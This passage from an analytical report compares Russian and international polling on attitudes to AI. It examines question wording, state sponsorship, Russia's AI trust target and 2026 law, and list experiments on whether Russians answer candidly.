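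The size of the gap depends on the question. The table pairs each Russian poll with an American one on a similar subject. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports Pew's February 2026 figures for personal impact. The figures for AI's present effect on society come from Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, in which most Americans considered the effect mixed.

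| Subject | Russia, favorable to unfavorable | United States, favorable to unfavorable | Russian ratio divided by American ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about AI in daily life | VTsIOM, 21% to 25% | Pew, 10% to 50% | 4.2 |
| Effect on oneself | VTsIOM, 64% to 19% | Pew, 23% to 31% | 4.5 |
| Overall effect | HSE, 41% to 11% | Ipsos, 10% to 35% | 13 |

Only the first pair uses the same question. The second pair covers different periods but gives a similar result. The gap in the HSE survey is about three times as large. If Russians had been 4.2 times as favorable as Americans on this question too, HSE's ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 3.7.

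That calculation is rough, because national differences can vary with the question and HSE's exact wording is unknown. But it is consistent with the concern about HSE's online panel. Correcting for a 1.5-fold excess of people who like AI would reduce the 13 to about 9, so differences in wording would still have to explain a good deal.

### Russia among other countries

Pew asked its question about concern and excitement over AI in 25 countries in 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned, according to IT-Online. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited. The share was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*.

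VTsIOM's 25% would put Russia between South Korea and the median country. The American figure is 25 points above Russia's, but it is also 16 points above the median, so Russia is only 9 points below the median. A Russian pollster that compared Russia with Germany or Japan instead of the United States might have published a less striking headline.

Pew repeated the question in a 2026 survey of 37 countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Concern was highest in Australia (53%), followed by the United States and Brazil (52% each), according to the Russian news site APN. Excited people outnumbered concerned people in a few countries, including Israel, Ghana, Nigeria and South Korea. In South Korea, 21% were more excited than concerned, the same share as in VTsIOM's poll.

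Russia does not seem to have been one of the 37 countries. APN, a Russian site, names about 20 of them but not Russia, which it would be unlikely to leave out. Russia was also absent from a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third of those respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

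The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found excitement and nervousness about AI nearly equal, often in the same people. On average, 51% said products and services that use AI excited them and 50% said these made them nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. *The British reserve* also lists the United States among the more anxious English-speaking countries. Russia was very probably not among the 32 countries, since Ipsos had left it out of the survey's other recent rounds.

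Ipsos also asks whether such products have more benefits than drawbacks. The share who agreed rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual review, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). VTsIOM's 64% for personal benefit is only slightly higher. The questions are worded differently, but the results again suggest that Russian opinion is fairly close to the international average.

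The Lloyd's Register Foundation World Risk Poll came closer to a direct comparison in 2019, when it asked people in more than 140 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next 20 years. Those answers predate ChatGPT by three years and are now mainly of historical interest. No later survey seems to have asked such a question in both Russia and many other countries.

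### Fear for jobs

Fedorov, VTsIOM's head, attributes the gap to Western fear of losing work to AI, a fear he says Russians do not share. In June, according to Prime, he called Russians "techno-optimists" who each consider themselves unique, and he expected this attitude to last quite a long time. But in November he told RIA Novosti he was sure fear would grow as these "illusions" began to crumble.

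In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the Academy of Sciences' 2024 survey, 44% of Russians saw AI as a danger to Russia's labor market, but a third could not say. Among people who gave a definite answer in 2024, about 77% of Americans and 66% of Russians were pessimistic, which narrows the gap between the countries from 20 points to 11.

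It is less clear that pessimism about jobs makes people worried about AI in general. In both South Korea and Australia, 76% of people expected job losses, but more South Koreans were excited than concerned. Americans who rated AI's risks as high seldom gave jobs as the main reason. According to the website New Space Economy (2025), 27% of them mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% the accuracy of information, 17% loss of control and only 9% job losses (about 5% of all American adults).

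However, McClain and Park note that job loss was already one of the top reasons for Americans' concern in 2021. That year, Pew asked people why they felt concerned, not why they thought the risks were high. A person may worry about losing a job and still consider another danger more serious for society.

Changes over time partly support the jobs explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72%, but the share more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%. Fear for jobs may therefore better explain young Americans' growing concern about AI than older Americans' worries.

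### Data centers and trust in institutions

Many Americans oppose the construction of data centers, which house the computers that run AI, and Russian polling has no obvious equivalent. American concern about AI had already reached 52% in Pew's 2023 survey, before data centers became a major national issue, and it was still 52% in 2026. The debate over data centers may be keeping concern high or giving people a new reason for it, but none of these surveys measured its effect on people's general view of AI.

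Americans also have little confidence in the institutions that are supposed to control AI:

- 67% doubt that the government can regulate it effectively, according to APN's summary of Pew's February survey.
- 65% say the government has done too little to regulate it, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.
- 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly, according to Semafor.

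By comparison, 55% of people in Pew's 25-country survey trusted their own country to regulate AI, eWeek reports.

In the Annenberg survey, Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were only somewhat more favorable to AI than Democrats. Among Republicans, 21% were positive and 38% negative, compared with 13% and 45% among Democrats. The gap should have been much larger if distrust of the government were the main cause of negative views. Trust in companies may matter more, but the survey results do not separate its effect from that of trust in the government.

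The comparison is incomplete for Russia because VTsIOM's published figures do not show whether Russians trust their government or companies to control AI, or whether those who do are more favorable to AI. Even if a survey asked directly about trust in the state, Russians might not answer candidly.

### Income, education and culture

People in high-income countries are more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). In 2025, Ipsos found that excitement about AI seemed to be linked to people's economic outlook (*Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*). Russian attitudes look more like those of middle-income countries, although the World Bank has classed Russia as high-income since 2024.

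*Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of surveys and foreign research by Goffe, an economist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, also describes Western societies as more cautious than developing economies. Goffe concludes that education and cultural identity play a decisive role. The HSE survey gives little evidence that education affects attitudes within Russia, since people without a degree were barely more negative than the whole sample. Cultural identity is harder to test because it can be used to explain almost any difference between two countries.

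### Media coverage

Russian news may also present AI differently from news in other countries. In September 2026, for example, RIA Novosti reported a CNN poll under a headline about three quarters of Americans being worried by AI, while Russian agencies have repeatedly reported Fedorov's view that Russians are not afraid of AI. Readers of such reports could come to see fear of AI as a Western attitude.

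These articles illustrate the coverage but are not evidence that it changes opinion. APN also reports to Russian readers that people in most countries expect AI to destroy jobs. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare the tone of a large sample of Russian and American news, then find out whether people who see more of the favorable coverage become more favorable to AI. Neither VTsIOM nor Pew did this in the surveys compared here.

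## Who pays for the polls, and how candidly Russians answer

The Russian state owns or controls the organizations behind most of the polls on AI, including HSE, VTsIOM, and two banks that build or sell AI services, Sber and VTB. The state also promotes AI and has set a target for public trust in it. Sponsors may therefore prefer favorable results, and respondents may keep unfavorable opinions to themselves.

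### What a sponsor can influence

A sponsor can get a favorable result without falsifying anything. Whoever chooses the question has a good deal of control over the answer, as the gap between VTsIOM's May and June polls shows. Sponsors also decide which results to announce first. HSE started with the four-to-one ratio on 20 November and waited two weeks to release its finding that few people know AI can sound confident when it is wrong.

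News outlets then choose what to report. In July, Karpenko reported on the state broadcaster's site that 64% of internet users expected to benefit from AI, and ended the article by reminding readers that the government had redrafted its AI bill to stimulate the industry. Readers could easily take the poll as support for the bill, though VTsIOM's question did not mention it. But the site does not publish only good news about AI. Six days earlier, it had reported that 40% of young specialists in Russia fear automation.

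The sponsors have different interests. Sber sells GigaChat and gains if customers think AI is popular. HSE teaches and studies AI, but its researchers have academic reputations to protect. A private recruitment service such as SuperJob attracts attention with any striking figure about jobs.

None of this shows that the published figures are wrong. Several state-linked sponsors have released results that did little to advance their interests. In the Sber poll, for example, 80% of respondents wanted AI to advise people and not decide for them.

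### The target for public trust

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in 2019. He amended it by decree no. 124 of 15 February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The amended strategy aims to raise citizens' trust in AI from 55% in 2022 to at least 80% by 2030, TASS reported.

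Trust matters to the government partly because the economic targets for AI would be difficult to meet if many people refused to use the technology. *How AI is developing in Russia*, an article on the website Gateway to Russia, reports that AI could contribute about 11.2 trillion rubles to the country's GDP by 2030, up from 0.2 trillion in 2022. Investment in AI is supposed to rise from 123 billion to 850 billion rubles.

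TASS's summary of the decree does not explain how the government measures trust. According to HSE's website on AI, a government survey of organizations and executive authorities supplies data for the strategy's indicators. Organizations can report how much AI they use, but not whether citizens trust it, so the trust figure must come from another source, most likely an opinion poll.

VTsIOM may be that source. In December 2024 it found that 52% of Russians trusted AI and 38% did not, according to TASS's *Over half of Russians trust AI technologies, survey shows*. VTsIOM said trust had not changed since 2022, which suggests an earlier figure close to the strategy's 55%. It questioned 1,600 people in 2024. The margin of error for comparing two random samples of that size is about 3.5 points, so a fall from 55% to 52% would be within it.

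Distrust rose by 6 points over the same two years. If trust did not change, the increase must have come from people who had been undecided. www1.ru's *Russians Don't Want AI to Govern the State* (2025) gives two of the reasons for distrust: mistaken decisions for which nobody is held accountable, and worries about data security.

Trust would have to rise by 28 points in six years to reach the target on VTsIOM's measure. In Sber's monitoring, more than 80% of Russians already consider AI useful, so an official who used that question instead could say the target had been met four years early. The target gives the government a reason to care about the wording of polls, although there is no sign that it has interfered with VTsIOM's.

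A poll that probably had a private sponsor was no less favorable to AI. In July 2026 RIA Novosti reported that more than half of Russians trusted AI, almost a third were neutral and one in ten distrusted it. The agency tagged the story with the name of the online retailer Ozon, the probable sponsor. The state pollster had found nearly four times as much distrust. A neutral option probably accounts for much of that difference, but the comparison does not support the idea that state ownership inflates trust.

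### The AI law of 2026

The first version of the government's AI bill, published on 18 March 2026, covered developing, introducing and using AI systems, according to the law firm BGP Litigation. In June the government produced a much narrower version. Vesti, citing Rossiyskaya Gazeta, described the change as a move from strict oversight to stimulating the industry.

Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the drafters removed rules on liability for AI use, provisions on copyright in AI-created works, and a ban on cross-border AI solutions. A presidential council on civil law had criticized the original draft, partly because some of its provisions contradicted the Civil Code. The new text applies only to general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

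The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill on 8 July, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported on 26 July that Putin had signed it. The law creates two privileged categories of AI model. Developers must build "sovereign" models entirely from Russian components, while "national" models may include foreign open-source components. Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional" moral values.

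*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) names Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT among the models large enough for the law to cover. If the government grants these models sovereign or national status, their developers can receive financial and other support, and the government can require some users to choose only from models with that status. Sber therefore has a stake in AI policy as well as in sales.

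The law lets AI users decide whether to label what they make with it. In the VTsIOM poll on the ethics of AI that iXBT covered on 27 July, the day after news broke that Putin had signed the law, 77% of respondents wanted such labels. A pollster that published only what suited its owner would probably have withheld that result, or at least delayed it.

OMI began its interviews for HSE nine days after the news of the signing and finished five days before the law's main provisions took effect. Some respondents had probably heard about the law, and favorable coverage may have slightly improved their view of AI. Their answers would still be sincere, even though the change in opinion would be temporary.

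### How a list experiment works

Preference falsification means giving a pollster a false answer because one's real view seems unsafe or unwelcome. Researchers often test for it with a list experiment. They randomly divide a sample into two groups, give both the same list of harmless items, and add one sensitive item to the second group's list. Respondents report only how many items apply to them, so usually nobody can tell what an individual thinks of the sensitive item.

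In an invented example, the harmless statements are "I drink tea every day", "I have been to Kazan" and "I own a dog". Out of 100 people in the first group, 20 agree with none of them, 35 with one, 30 with two and 15 with all three. The average is (35 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 15 × 3)/100, or 1.40. The second group also sees "AI does more harm than good", and its average is 1.58. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference of 0.18 means an estimated 18% agree with the added statement. If only 11% said so when asked directly, about 7% of the sample would be hiding that view.

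The method needs large samples because the harmless items add random variation. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points with 1,600 people and about 5 with 6,452, the size of HSE's sample. An ordinary Russian poll would therefore be too small to detect the 7-point gap in the example, but one as large as RoAIRR could just detect it.

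Answers at the ends of the scale also aren't secret. Someone in the second group who answers "four" reveals that they agree with the sensitive statement, and someone who answers "none" reveals that they disagree with it. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless items so that few people agree with all of them or with none.

### Experiments on support for Putin

The best-known Russian experiments concern Putin's approval rating. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) estimated his support in early 2015 at about 80%, within 10 points of the share who said they supported him when asked directly.

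In January of that year, one group saw the names of the party leaders Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. A second group saw the same names plus Putin's. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92, which put Putin's support at 81%. The direct question gave 86%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The team repeated the work in 2020–22 with the Levada Center, which interviewed about 1,600 people at home in each round. This time the gaps were much larger. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) also reports placebo experiments, in which the added name was one that Russians have no obvious reason to lie about, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. The table shows some of the results.

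| Added name | Date | Support, direct question | Support, list experiment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 81% | −5 |
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% (two lists) | −23 and −21 |
| Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Alexei Navalny, opposition leader | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | −21 |
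| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | −14 |

The list experiment probably understated support for both Putin and Brezhnev because of artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount the items on a longer list. Taken alone, the Putin results suggest that about a fifth of Russians falsely claimed to support him, but measured support for Brezhnev, who died in 1982, fell by just as much. If fear explained the gaps, Russians would have to be roughly as afraid of rejecting Brezhnev as of rejecting Putin, and not afraid of admitting support for Navalny soon after his arrest. Frye and colleagues thought it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they did not rule out some false answers.

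In June 2022, the Putin gap was 7 points larger than the Castro gap, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Falsification may therefore have been small, but the experiments cannot rule it out. When the researchers replaced the politicians on the lists with everyday statements, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, leaving no excess for Putin that fear could explain.

Other experiments suggest somewhat more dishonesty. Frye and colleagues cite work by Kirill Kalinin and by Henry Hale that generally found more falsification about voting for Putin than about supporting him. They also cite an experiment with online samples by Noah Buckley and colleagues in which the list had the opposite error and overstated support. The size and even the direction of the error seem to vary with the method, so a list experiment about AI on HSE's online panel would need its own placebo.

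### People who refuse to take part

A list experiment can reveal false answers only from people who agree to an interview. The cooperation rate is roughly the share of people who agree to take part when interviewers reach them. In Levada's surveys for Frye and colleagues, it fell from 54% in June 2021 to 43% in June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had been almost as low before the war, at 45% in November 2020.

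Multiplying these rates by Putin's approval shows how much refusals could matter. The last two columns below count people per 100 reached.

| Survey | Cooperation rate | Support for Putin among participants | Participants who supported him | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 45% | 63% | 28 | 17 |
| June 2021 | 54% | 69% | 37 | 17 |
| June 2022 | 43% | 84% | 36 | 7 |

Between 2021 and 2022, the number of supporters per 100 people hardly changed, while the number of other participants fell by 10. Refusals by Putin's critics could explain the whole rise in approval from 69% to 84%, without anyone changing their mind. Equally, critics could have become supporters while people of all opinions refused more often. The comparison with November 2020 suggests a real rise, since 8 more people per 100 were supporters in 2022 even though slightly fewer took part.

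Cooperation rates show how many people refused to take part, but not who they were. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly and checking whether those who dropped out after February 2022 had given more critical answers before then.

Even if many political critics refused to take part, the effect on a poll about AI would probably be modest. Suppose critics would have made up 19% of participants (10 out of 53, as in the table), all of them refused, and they dislike AI twice as often as everyone else. Including them would raise HSE's negative share from 11% to about 13%. OMI's online panel recruits people differently from Levada, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. People who refuse because technology doesn't interest them are probably a bigger problem for HSE than people who refuse out of fear.

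### Whether AI is a sensitive subject

Russians can criticize AI, and even the government's policy on it, without obvious danger. On 27 November, for example, Business FM interviewed an expert who thought a digital ministry document could hold back Russian models with bureaucracy. Criticizing the president or the war is far riskier. Vesti reported in October that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko had presented the lack of bans as a strength of the Russian approach. A person who prefers stricter rules therefore disagrees with the government, but on a fairly technical matter.

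The answers also suggest people felt free to be unenthusiastic. In the HSE survey, 40% gave the mixed answer, which would be odd if respondents thought they had to praise AI. In VTsIOM's May poll, 59% wanted AI to play no role in governing the country.

The mixed answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a respondent who dislikes AI but does not want to seem backward can choose it without being very dishonest. If a fifth of the mixed group were really negative, the negative share would be 19% instead of 11%, and the ratio of positive to negative answers would fall from 3.7 to 2.2.

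HSE's respondents answered online, without an interviewer. This should reduce the wish to appear modern, which probably distorts answers about AI more often than fear of the state does. It does less to reassure people who worry about surveillance, since a panel company usually has its members' contact details and can link them to their answers.

Private polls offer another check. Only 13% of SuperJob's respondents were afraid of AI, so people do not seem to be gloomier when the sponsor is private. But a respondent who fears the authorities may not trust a private Russian company either, so these polls test the sponsor's influence better than they test candor.

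There is more reason for caution when AI involves state access to personal information. In *Искусственный интеллект в России: проблема доверия* ("Artificial intelligence in Russia: the problem of trust"), Glebova and Perova (2024) use statistics and opinion polls to examine why Russians trust or distrust AI. They describe Russia as a country of "techno-optimists" who view digital technology favorably, but find mixed reactions to sharing personal data with the state. They also ask whether the authorities could exploit public trust in AI to strengthen control.

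A person can like chatbots and still distrust a government database. HSE's general question about AI probably made respondents think of chatbots, which makes it one of the less sensitive questions a pollster could ask on the subject. Respondents had more reason to answer falsely about AI in social support, because benefit offices hold data on family income and health. A question about police use of facial recognition would be even more sensitive.

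Even if AI were as sensitive a topic as Putin, positive answers would probably still outnumber negative ones. In June 2022, 84% of respondents said they supported Putin when asked directly. The list experiment put his support 21 points lower, a gap equal to a quarter of those who had said they supported him. If fear explained the whole gap, and a quarter of HSE's positive respondents were also hiding a negative view, the true figures would be about 31% positive and 21% negative. The placebo results make it unlikely that so many people hid their views, even about Putin.

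HSE could test for this fairly cheaply in its next survey. It could tell a random half of respondents that a state university was running the survey and the other half that a private research company was, then compare their answers on chatbots, benefit claims and facial recognition. If naming the university raised approval only for facial recognition, answers to the general question would be reasonably safe from this pressure.
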